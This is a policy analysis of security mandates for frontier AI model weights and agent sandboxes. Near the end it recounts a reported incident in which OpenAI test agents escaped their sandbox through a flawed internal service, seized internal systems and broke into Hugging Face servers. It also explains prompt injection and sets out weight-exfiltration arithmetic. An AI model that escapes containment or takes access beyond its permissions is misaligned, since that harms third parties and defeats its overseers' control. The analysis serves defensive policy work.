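New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments aligned the act with California's law. New York's wording is slightly more demanding, since the bill published by the New York State Senate requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it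 "handles" each matter, while California's law asks how it "approaches" each one.

The larger difference is the regulator, the Department of Financial Services, which has broad powers to make and enforce rules. Developers must file disclosure statements with the department's new AI office and fund it, according to BillTrack50, which is also the source of the New York penalties in the table. A regulator with its own income can hire people to read the frameworks and ask questions. It may also be able to specify what a framework has to contain, which would leave less room for vague commitments.

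The governor of Illinois signed the state's law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), or on 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins. The law is the first of the three to require an independent audit, which large developers must obtain every year from 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini places the framework duty among the later obligations too, so on its reading the duty that matters most for weights starts a year after the law's "effective date" of 1 January 2027.

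The Illinois audit would correct one of the main faults of the 2017 rule for defense contractors, which let companies vouch for their own compliance. Illinois is also less likely to face a shortage of auditors than the Pentagon, which needed enough assessors for about 77,000 companies. Few AI developers have both a model above the computing threshold and revenues above $500 million.

The developer hires the auditor, and under the same arrangement, card industry scanning services certified an insecure shop. Even an honest auditor can confirm only that the developer followed its own framework. That makes the developer's policy more believable, but it doesn't make a weak policy stricter.

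### Europe's "Security Goal"

The European Union's AI Act sets a vague standard for security, requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then.

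A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the duty in the Act applies whether or not a company signs. Each signatory sets a Security Goal that names the attackers its defenses should stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any others the company expects. The company must adopt the security measures listed in an appendix or others that achieve the same objectives.

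The code is more demanding than SB 53, because a company can't comply by accurately describing a weak policy. But it still leaves room for judgment about the most capable attackers. A developer that expected a foreign intelligence service to target its weights would have to include that service in its security goal, so it has some reason to play down the threat.

The European Commission's AI Office oversees compliance. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. These powers are four months old, so it is too early to judge whether they have changed how developers protect weights.

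### Defense contracts

The US government can also impose security conditions as a customer. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for 2026 directs the Department of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems it uses and to write the requirements into its contracts. The framework must cover threats such as insiders, tampering and theft, and can build on CMMC, the Department's existing program for checking contractors' cybersecurity.

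The act required a status report to Congress by 16 June 2026. Four weeks after that date, the Department suspended the outside audits that were to become the core of CMMC. If the AI requirements extend the program in its present form, developers would mostly assess themselves.

### The export rule that set a level of security

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department issued in the last days of the Biden administration, came closest to a mandate to protect model weights by a deadline. It limited which countries could buy advanced US chips and, for the first time, required licenses to export the weights of certain AI models. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, unless an openly available model was more powerful. Companies based in the United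 States and some allied countries could use an exception to export weights to most places without a license.

The security conditions applied to operators of large data centers that wanted the status of "validated end user". This status let an operator receive advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment. The text of the rule, published by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), set conditions including these:

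- Baseline: each data center had to meet the requirements of FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the federal cloud program, plus nine further controls from the same NIST catalog. It had to treat model weights as information whose theft, alteration or loss would do severe harm.
- Storage: weights had to sit on dedicated devices that no other organization used.
- Interfaces: the operator had to work out how much data each connection to the weights needed to send, and cap it at that rate.
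- Staff: the operator had to vet everyone with unescorted access and run a program to detect insider threats. It could not consider people who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services.
- Buildings: the core server areas could have no windows. Guards had to patrol at all hours, unless the site had an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

The rule on interfaces applied to any connection fast enough to let someone extract the weights within six months. Such a connection could give access only through a narrow, well-defined interface that the operator had reviewed for this kind of theft. For one terabyte of weights, the threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second. A chatbot that sends 80 characters a second to each of 1,000 users would exceed it, so the rule would have covered ordinary commercial services.

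An assessor accredited by FedRAMP had to attest every year that the data center met the baseline. The assessor needed experience certifying a cloud provider at the High level. BIS could read the results, inspect records and facilities, and revoke the operator's status in one country or worldwide. It could also refuse the operator further chips. Losing access to chips would have hurt a data center company far more than a $1 million penalty, and BIS could have cut off access without first winning a lawsuit.

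The rule used FedRAMP's standard and assessors but did not require a FedRAMP authorization. Without that requirement, operators would have avoided a long federal review like the one Microsoft's GCC High went through, but BIS would have needed its own experts to check the assessors' work.

The largest gap in these requirements was domestic. They were conditions on exports and on a special status for data center operators, so an American developer that kept its weights in the United States and did not need the status could have ignored them, even though its own offices and research systems might be the easiest places to steal the weights from.

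### How the rule ended

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave companies 120 days from the rule's publication on 15 January 2025 to comply with most of it, which set a deadline of 15 May 2025. Companies had 365 days, until 15 January 2026, to meet the conditions covering the baseline, AI-specific measures and the vetting of staff.

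On 13 May 2025, two days before the first deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The chipmaker Nvidia had also opposed it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). BIS did not single out the security conditions for criticism, but they were dropped with the rest of the rule in a dispute about who could buy American chips.

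The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. In May 2026, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the order not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce had argued that the order only described how it would use its discretion. By the time of GAO's decision, the security deadline had passed with no consequences for any company that ignored it.

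The diffusion rule formally ended on 19 November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the government never enforced it. The new rule focuses on computing power. For example, it requires licenses for chips destined for data centers that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the new rule also deletes the export category for model weights.

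The diffusion rule therefore provides no evidence about whether such rules produce certificates, change practices or prevent attacks. Its text shows that officials can write specific security conditions for weights and attach a strong penalty to them. Whether data centers could have met those conditions in a year is unknown. A future mandate would be less likely to be abandoned in the same way if Congress passed it as a separate law, because the next administration could not then drop it along with an unpopular trade policy.

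### RAND's three regimes and a voluntary alternative

The RAND report by Mitch and colleagues sets out three ways to make AI developers meet a common security standard, and a fourth option that relies on cooperation. The table gives the main features and the researchers' ratings.

| | Government standards | Authorization for federal use | Industry certification | Self-regulation with government help |
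|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would run it | A new institute in the Commerce Department | An extension of FedRAMP | An industry consortium | Each company, with voluntary government support |
| Who would have to take part | All developers of high-risk general-purpose models | Developers that sell to federal agencies | Developers that join | Nobody |
| Main checks | Audits, inspections and government break-in tests | Vulnerability scans and outside audits | Vulnerability scans and outside audits | None required |
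| Strongest sanction | Suspension of operations | Loss of authorization | Loss of certification and publicity | None |
| Security achieved | High | Medium | Medium-low | Low |
| Likely compliance | High | Medium | Medium-low | Low |
| Burden on industry | High | Medium | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgments based on seven US case studies and interviews, but the researchers' reasoning about incentives is still useful. A program that companies can leave must keep its requirements mild enough that they stay, so the two middle options are unlikely to produce defenses against a determined foreign government.

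Only the first option explicitly aims to protect against nation-states, and it would need a new law from Congress. Developers would register their models, assess themselves and submit a security plan. Officials would review and approve the plan, then inspect the company. After that, developers would send quarterly risk reports. Government specialists would also try to break in, which would test security without relying on an assessor the company pays or on the company's own documents.

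Authorization for federal use would be quicker to set up, because the White House budget office could create it through policy and procurement rules. But FedRAMP's history suggests that once many agencies rely on a model, officials may find it as hard to refuse its developer as they did to refuse Microsoft.

The industry option resembles the payment card standard but would be harder to enforce. Card brands can insist on compliance because a shop that loses the right to take cards loses sales at once, whereas a developer that leaves an AI consortium would mainly suffer embarrassment. Mitch and colleagues see a compensating advantage in having the companies' engineers write the rules, because they know which controls would work in practice and may take their own standard more seriously.

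Under the fourth option, the government would help write standards, share intelligence about attackers, and give developers access to its break-in testing and personnel vetting. Some of this is hard for a company to buy. A private employer cannot, for example, search classified files for a job applicant's links to a foreign intelligence service. This help would also be valuable under a mandate, so the government could start offering it before Congress decides whether to impose one.

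The three state laws require developers to meet standards that the developers choose themselves, an approach that matches none of these options.

### The case against mandates, and the replies

The most obvious objection is that strict controls slow down researchers who need to work with the weights, and small firms have fewer people to absorb the extra work. Mitch and colleagues warn that heavy requirements could raise barriers to entry and harm American competitiveness. The states have largely addressed the concern about small firms with the $500 million revenue threshold. But a well-funded start-up with few customers could train a model worth stealing while its revenue is far below that. Legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need further legislation.

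Critics of detailed rules also fear that the rules will go out of date. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. FIPS 140 offers some support for this concern, since its certificates can discourage vendors from fixing bugs. A rule that names the attackers a developer must be able to stop but leaves the methods open would go out of date more slowly, though inspectors would find it harder to check.

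Developers of open-weight models, who publish their weights for anyone to download, have a different complaint, because a permanent duty to keep weights secret would outlaw their product. The existing rules avoid this. SB 53 covers only unreleased weights, the diffusion rule exempted intentional publication, and the European code's security commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights. The code also exempts models less capable than one already available for download, because a thief would gain little from them. Some protection before release still makes sense, since an intruder who secretly altered the weights could affect everyone who later downloaded them.

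Competition with foreign rivals is used to argue both for and against a mandate. A US mandate would add costs that a Chinese developer does not bear, and state laws have limited reach abroad. New York's applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a foreign company with no presence or customers there can disregard it. But a rival that steals a finished model avoids the cost of training it, so security that prevents the theft protects the lead that opponents of regulation want to preserve. Whether a particular control helps or hurts that lead depends on how much it slows research and how likely it is to stop a thief, and neither side has good figures for that.

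Mitch and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous policymakers think AI could become and whether they trust market incentives to contain the danger. People who expect catastrophic misuse have reason to accept the burden of government standards, while those who expect ordinary commercial theft can reasonably leave more to the companies, which would bear much of the loss.

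### Voluntary schemes and federal bills

Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary federal framework for AI developers, but critics call it de facto licensing. A voluntary program has that effect if developers that stay out lose something they need, such as government contracts or permission to release a product on time. Critics could say the same of RAND's authorization for federal use if private customers began to demand it, much as large defense contractors demanded CMMC certificates from suppliers that were not yet required to have them.

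Congress has not passed a general security requirement for frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and the American AI Security Act of September 2026 are pending bills. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a Senate paper from November 2026, is a proposal with no legal force.

A federal law could override state rules as well as add to them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict, but that condition protects only the reporting duty. If Congress preempted the state laws without setting its own standard for weights, developers could no longer be legally required even to keep their published security promises.

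## What a dated mandate could achieve for model weights

California, New York and Illinois let each developer decide how well to protect its weights. A law that set a minimum would need a way to describe levels of protection. Several recent proposals use the SL1 to SL5 scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), for which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues interviewed 31 experts.

### RAND's five security levels

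| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights, access logs, a second login step |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, hardware login keys, tracking of copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A few central storage sites, approval by several people for each copy, break-in tests using employees' accounts |
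| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, FedRAMP High controls |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top secret material |

Each level includes the controls of the levels below it. With a hardware login key, such as a YubiKey, a stolen password is not enough to log in. In confidential computing, a chip decrypts data only inside a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot read.

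Nevo and colleagues estimated which controls would probably stop which attackers, and did not intend the levels as a standard. Their experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop everyone, while others thought no defense could seriously hinder the strongest states. A law requiring companies to "reach SL4" by a certain date would therefore require assessors to certify something that experts cannot agree on. A safer law would name particular controls, mostly from SL2 and SL3.

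The levels also differ in how long they take to reach. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought developers could carry out most of their urgent recommendations within about a year. They thought SL5 was not yet possible and that the missing technology might take five years to develop.

### The SL5 Standard

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies, published a first attempt to turn the highest security level, SL5, into written requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) aims to make developers able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. It is designed to protect against an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

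The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalog of controls behind FedRAMP. An overlay keeps NIST's text, fills in some of its blanks and adds instructions. For example, one NIST control requires an organization to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of data, and to test its defenses at an interval it chooses. The overlay adds that hardware must limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The draft covers 43 controls, across ten families, that were chosen because they take years to prepare. It leaves most ordinary controls to existing baselines.

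Chips have the least flexible timetable. The draft requires AI accelerators, the chips that run the models, to refuse unsigned code and to block the host computer from reading their memory. Chipmakers have to build in such features before they finalize a design, so asking for them once the chip is on sale is too late. Buildings are also hard to change afterwards, and the secure rooms need walls, floors and ceilings shielded against radio signals. Two specially vetted people must be present in these rooms at all times, and the draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

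The protected network has no connection to the internet. It suits a company that uses its most capable model internally, for instance to automate AI research, but customers could not reach that model online. A law requiring this design for all frontier models would in effect ban companies from selling access to them.

The draft is not ready to become law. It gives no figure for the data cap, and it lets a company's own security officer certify its buildings, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question. It would also depend on FIPS 140-3 validation, another slow program, because each link between sites needs two encryption devices from different suppliers, and both must contain modules validated at Level 3 or higher.

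NIST plans an official alternative, an overlay for AI developers, but it is further behind. The overlay is part of *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project that NIST renamed in October 2026. So far the project lists only a concept paper and an outline for a different use, predictive AI. In the meantime, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers protect weights with existing NIST standards, such as the baseline for high-impact systems.

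### What outsiders know about developers' security

Much of the public evidence is developers' own commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes ASL-3, Anthropic's security standard for its more capable models, which covers attacks by criminal groups, corporate spies and the company's own employees. It covers state hackers only if they use broad, untargeted techniques, and it excludes "novel attack chains". This scope roughly matches RAND's SL3. Anthropic expected to need protection against states later, especially if AI progress sped up dramatically. The paper criticizes Anthropic for not setting a measurable threshold, without which an assessor has little to test.

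RAND's researchers have become slightly more optimistic that frontier developers take ordinary precautions. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues wrote that these developers had not yet fully carried out RAND's urgent recommendations, which included centralizing copies of the weights and cutting the number of people with access. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower security levels. Both reports rely on experts and documents, not inspections. Security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 Standard, but their companies do not necessarily meet it.

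Some failures are public, though other thefts may have gone unnoticed. Nevo and colleagues counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In July 2026 OpenAI said that two of its models had hacked Hugging Face, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026). The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, as International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reported in August. "Secrets" usually means passwords and access keys, which a thief would also want. The incident shows that internal barriers at a leading developer failed, although an agent inside the company is not the same as a foreign spy.

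### Which controls are ready for a deadline

A control is ready for a dated mandate if companies can already buy or build it and an assessor can tell whether it works. Four controls are nearly ready.

| Control | What the rule could require | How an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware login keys | Everyone who can reach the weights, or the code that handles them, must use one | Try to log in with a correct password but no key |
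| Inventory of copies | The company must know where every copy is and who is responsible for it | Hide a dummy model on the network and see whether the company finds it |
| Two-person approval | Nobody can copy the weights, or change the code that guards them, alone | Try to copy a dummy model from one employee's account |
| Outbound data limits | Hardware must cap the links that do not serve customers | Send dummy data over each link and time it |

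None of this can be checked over the internet the way a website's certificate can, so a government team or an accredited firm would have to visit and get access to the company's network and buildings. Some checks could then run continuously. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes software that sits inside the protected system and keeps trying to send data out. A regulator could receive the results automatically, much as CISA receives reports from agencies' dashboards.

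Companies can easily count how many people have access to model weights, but it is hard to decide what the limit should be. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, 20 people can copy the weights and 50 can work with them directly on an isolated network. Some experts wanted only a few dozen people to have any access, while others thought such cuts unnecessary or unworkable. A mandate could require companies to report the number to the regulator before anyone sets a limit.

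Confidential computing is not ready at the scale of a frontier model. The experts in the 2024 study overwhelmingly supported it, but Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and that chipmakers do not claim their chips resist physical attacks. A fixed deadline could leave developers waiting for a suitable product, as OpenSSL's customers had to wait for a certified one.

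Defense against the strongest states is even less suitable for a dated mandate. Testers can prove the defenses inadequate by breaking in, but their failure to do so is much weaker evidence that the defenses are adequate, because a foreign intelligence service may know of flaws that the testers do not.

### What an outbound data limit buys

A thief can send a password in a single message, but a model's weights are much larger. Suppose they occupy one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The table shows how long a thief would need to send them over different links, and how much time compressing them first could save.

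| Limit | Uncompressed | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 6 days | 22 hours |
| 5 percent of the weights per year | 20 years | 15 months | 73 days |

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that a thief willing to repair the model afterwards could shrink it 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality. The researchers ran their full tests on small models, so the figures for frontier models are uncertain. RAND had already advised developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file.

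A cap gives the company time to notice the theft. If its staff have a 2 percent chance of detecting the thief on any given day, they will catch a 93-day theft about 85 percent of the time, a six-day theft 11 percent of the time, and a two-hour theft almost never. At a company that does not monitor its network, the cap only makes the thief wait. The cap's main advantage over other defenses is that a limit built into the hardware still holds after an intruder has taken control of the software.

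Ordinary traffic is the main obstacle to capping outbound data. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A 1-megabit link could serve about 360,000 such users if they spread their requests evenly. A service with 100 million users would send out three terabytes a day. A cap high enough for that traffic would also let a thief steal a one-terabyte model in about eight hours. If the company divided the traffic among 20 sites, each with its own cap, a thief at one site would need about a week, but the company would have 20 copies to guard. Pictures and video would require much higher caps.

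The 5 percent limit in the table is RAND's example for SL4, and it applies to all of a protected site's connections together. For a one-terabyte model, that lets each site serve only about 4,600 text users. This helps explain why some of the experts considered caps extremely useful and cheap, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive. Both views can be right, because a cap causes little disruption on a link used for backups or maintenance but severely restricts one that serves customers.

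Customer traffic needs a different control. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate server that checks the model's answers for hidden data. The paper estimates that this check would lengthen a theft from two days to more than a year. But the method detects only data hidden in the answers, and the paper warns that it is not sufficient alone.

### How a company could comply and still be exposed

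Suppose a rule says that no connection from a server storing the weights may exceed 1 megabit per second. A company installs the caps on its main storage system and passes inspection. Its researchers keep another copy on a faster network for experiments, and a cloud provider holds a third. The main system has 50 connections, each within the limit, so a thief who uses them all can take the weights in less than two days. An employee could also carry the weights out on a drive.

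Nevo and colleagues warn that strong protection on one route does not make up for weakness on another. The rule would therefore have to limit the total data leaving each site, count removable drives as well as network links, and apply to every copy, so the inventory has to come before the cap.

The mandate's wording should also account for compression. RAND suggests that no more than 50 gigabytes a month should leave an SL5 network. At that rate, a one-terabyte model compressed to a sixteenth of its size could leave in less than six weeks if no other control stopped it. RAND also suggests other controls at that level, including approval by several people before data leaves. A regulator that relied on the number alone would have to revise it whenever compression improved.

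### A draft mandate

Suppose Congress passes a law that takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers every company that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, whatever its revenue, and any cloud provider that stores the weights. The law stops applying to a model when its developer deliberately publishes the weights.

| Deadline | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | Hardware login keys and a complete inventory of copies | Logins without a key, and a search for hidden dummy models |
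| 1 July 2028 | Two-person approval for copying, and hardware caps on links that do not serve customers | An attempt to remove a dummy model using one employee's account |
| 1 July 2029 | Resistance to the attackers in SL3 | A break-in exercise lasting several weeks, with access to the system's design |
| Two years after at least two suppliers sell suitable chips | Confidential computing wherever weights are in use | Physical and software attacks on sample machines |

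Nevo and colleagues thought developers would need a year or so for most of the urgent measures they proposed, and the first two deadlines fall within that time. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes a similar order for preventing secret tampering with models, with defenses against criminals and insiders first and defenses against foreign intelligence agencies later. The draft sets no date for SL5, because nobody could yet certify that a company had reached it.

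A federal regulator would assign and pay the assessors who check compliance, using a fee on developers. Developers could not choose their own. The assessors should include people who have worked against foreign intelligence services, because few commercial auditors have that experience.

The regulator may grant a waiver for one control on one named system for up to 180 days, but only if the company adds a temporary protection. It cannot renew the waiver. Each year it publishes how many waivers it has granted, without naming the systems.

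A site that fails the test may not receive the weights of any new covered model until it passes, but services already running there can continue. A developer with a finished model and nowhere to run it would lose money every day, so it would have a strong reason to fix the problem quickly. The regulator must offer a retest within 30 days so that a shortage of assessors does not become an accidental ban.

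### Testing the draft against earlier failures

The draft avoids some of the problems that let other regimes certify weak security. Unlike merchants, who pick their own scanning services, developers would not pick their assessors. A written plan for two-person approval would not count if one person could still copy the dummy model. Between visits, though, the regulator would still depend on the company to report a new copy of the weights or a new network link.

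Narrow scope is a harder problem. A mandate that covers cloud providers and every copy of the weights closes the most obvious gaps, but a company can still leave a copy off its inventory by mistake. Hidden dummy models test whether the company's searches work, which is better evidence that it has found every copy than the inventory itself.

The rules could also go out of date. The regulator would need to review the data caps at least once a year and warn companies before lowering them. The rules on login keys and two-person approval should last longer because they do not depend on the model's size or design.

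Postponement is the most serious risk. If most leading developers were about to fail in June 2028, officials would face the same pressure that led the Pentagon to suspend its outside audits. The draft reduces that pressure by starting with controls that companies can already buy. It also avoids interrupting existing services, a prospect that made it so difficult to refuse Microsoft's GCC High. But a government that wants its country's next model released quickly could still postpone the deadline.

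If the mandate worked, the tests would show that developers had changed their practices, but not how many thefts those changes had prevented. Decoy copies of the weights might provide some evidence of this, because an intruder who opened one would trigger an alarm. RAND includes decoys in its SL3 benchmark but notes that many experts think they are ineffective.

### Objections

Because a mandate would cover so few companies, regulators could check each one thoroughly. If ten developers had five sites each and every site needed a two-week test once a year, two full-time teams could do the work. Critics could still say that a mandate makes little sense for so few companies, since regulators would have no large group of similar firms outside the rule to compare them with, and the biggest developers might shape the requirements to suit themselves.

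*From Principles to Rules* (2024) responds to the concern that detailed rules go out of date by arguing that regulators could draw on the national security community, which has long experience with sophisticated attackers, to specify security requirements. That helps with writing the rules, but not with every change in the technology. RAND warns that data caps may stop being practical if much smaller models become dangerous, because their weights would be easier to remove. But chips and buildings take so long to prepare that waiting for the technology to settle could leave developers without protection when they need it.

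A detailed audit of a developer's weaknesses would be almost as useful to an intelligence service trying to steal the weights as to the regulator, so the regulator could publish only whether each site passed and how many waivers it granted. Outsiders would then have to trust the regulator, so Congress could let cleared auditors from the Government Accountability Office repeat a sample of the tests. These auditors could report whether the regulator had missed or excused any weaknesses without publishing the weaknesses themselves.

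The mandate would also do little against distillation, in which a rival asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The rival never needs access to the weights, and it gets the answers through the same connection as ordinary customers. Brown and colleagues note that models made this way usually perform much worse than the original, but the studies they cite date from 2023 and 2024. RAND recommends at SL3 that developers limit the number of questions per account and look for suspicious patterns. These measures are a poor fit for a fixed deadline, because a rival can spread its questions over many accounts and an assessor cannot easily tell a rival from a large customer. Distillation makes weight security less valuable, but protecting the weights is still useful as long as the copy is worse than the original.

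A thief who learns how a developer built its model may not need to steal the model itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Such methods can leak through code, documents or a conversation at a conference. Hardware caps cannot stop someone from passing on a secret that fits in one sentence, and although an assessor can check whether one employee is able to copy a terabyte of weights, there is no similar check on what that employee remembers. Stricter protection would mean dividing up research teams and restricting what their members discuss and where they travel.

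## What a dated mandate could achieve for agent sandboxing

A developer runs its agents inside its own network, whereas a spy who wants the developer's weights has to get in first. An agent's sandbox, like an outbound data limit, has to let some traffic through, and those exceptions cause most of the difficulty in regulating sandboxes.

### What a sandbox restricts

| Resource | Typical limit | Why an agent may need an exception |
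|---|---|---|
| Files | One project folder | The project uses code stored elsewhere |
| Network | No connections | The agent has to install software or read documentation |
| Credentials (passwords and access keys) | None | It has to query a database or submit its work |
| Processes | A few approved programs | It has to run and test the code it writes |
| Spending | A fixed budget for computing and purchases | Some tasks take days |

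Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a bug in its billing software. The agent must download the libraries the software depends on, run the program and submit the repair, so its sandbox needs exceptions for network access, processes and credentials. Without them, the agent would be safe but could do little more than suggest a fix.

Each exception can also be misused, either by the agent or by an attacker. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read, a technique known as prompt injection. If the agent follows them, the attacker gains whatever access the company gave the agent.

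### Testing, internal research and customers' machines

Developers often turn off other safeguards when they test a model, to see what it could do without them. The sandbox then has to provide most of the protection. It can also be strict, since nobody depends on what the agent produces during a test.

Agents that help with a developer's own research need far more access. They may write training code, start experiments on large computer clusters and work close to the model weights. Strict limits slow this research down, so staff have a reason to ask for exceptions. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about risk, assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

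When an agent runs on a customer's machine, the developer controls the product but not the computer. The customer chooses which folders and accounts the agent can use and may be able to turn the sandbox off. A mandate on developers could require safe default settings but could not make customers keep them.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

The best-documented sandbox failure happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The agents went looking for the test answers on other companies' systems. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

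- Late May: an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- 5 July: after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July.
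- 8 July: agents reached the internet again.
- 11–13 July: agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
- 19 July: another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents could use a supporting service inside OpenAI's network, and that service had previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox.

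The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. They gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. The company found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

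*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the hack "a significant security incident". According to Fortune (2026), the safeguards on one AI lab's model got in the way when Hugging Face's response team tried to use it for defense, so the team used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead.

OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its largest training runs. It now requires high-risk code to run in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. It also monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools during training and testing. After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

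OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for customers. Both figures come from tests that OpenAI ran after it knew what to look for. Still, the second figure suggests that results from one setting may not apply to another.

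### The "kill switch" bill

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

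Under the bill, penalties could reach $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. Those decisions matter because the bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" broadly. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, summarizes it as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. Without narrower rules, an agent that deleted a customer's files might qualify.

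A shutdown requirement is easy to test, since an inspector can order a drill and time it. It would also require real work, because in August OpenAI was still developing tools to halt tests across the whole company.

A shutdown switch helps only if someone decides to use it. OpenAI's staff knew in June that agents were misusing an internal service and let the test continue. In July they learned of the intrusion at Hugging Face about a week after it began. The Department of Homeland Security would have known even less, and it could make little use of the bill's power to order a shutdown until someone reported the problem.

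The government already has another way to make a model unavailable. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, and Roll Call reports that Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Such controls can block customers' access to a model, but they were not designed to stop a developer's internal tests.

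### Existing guidance

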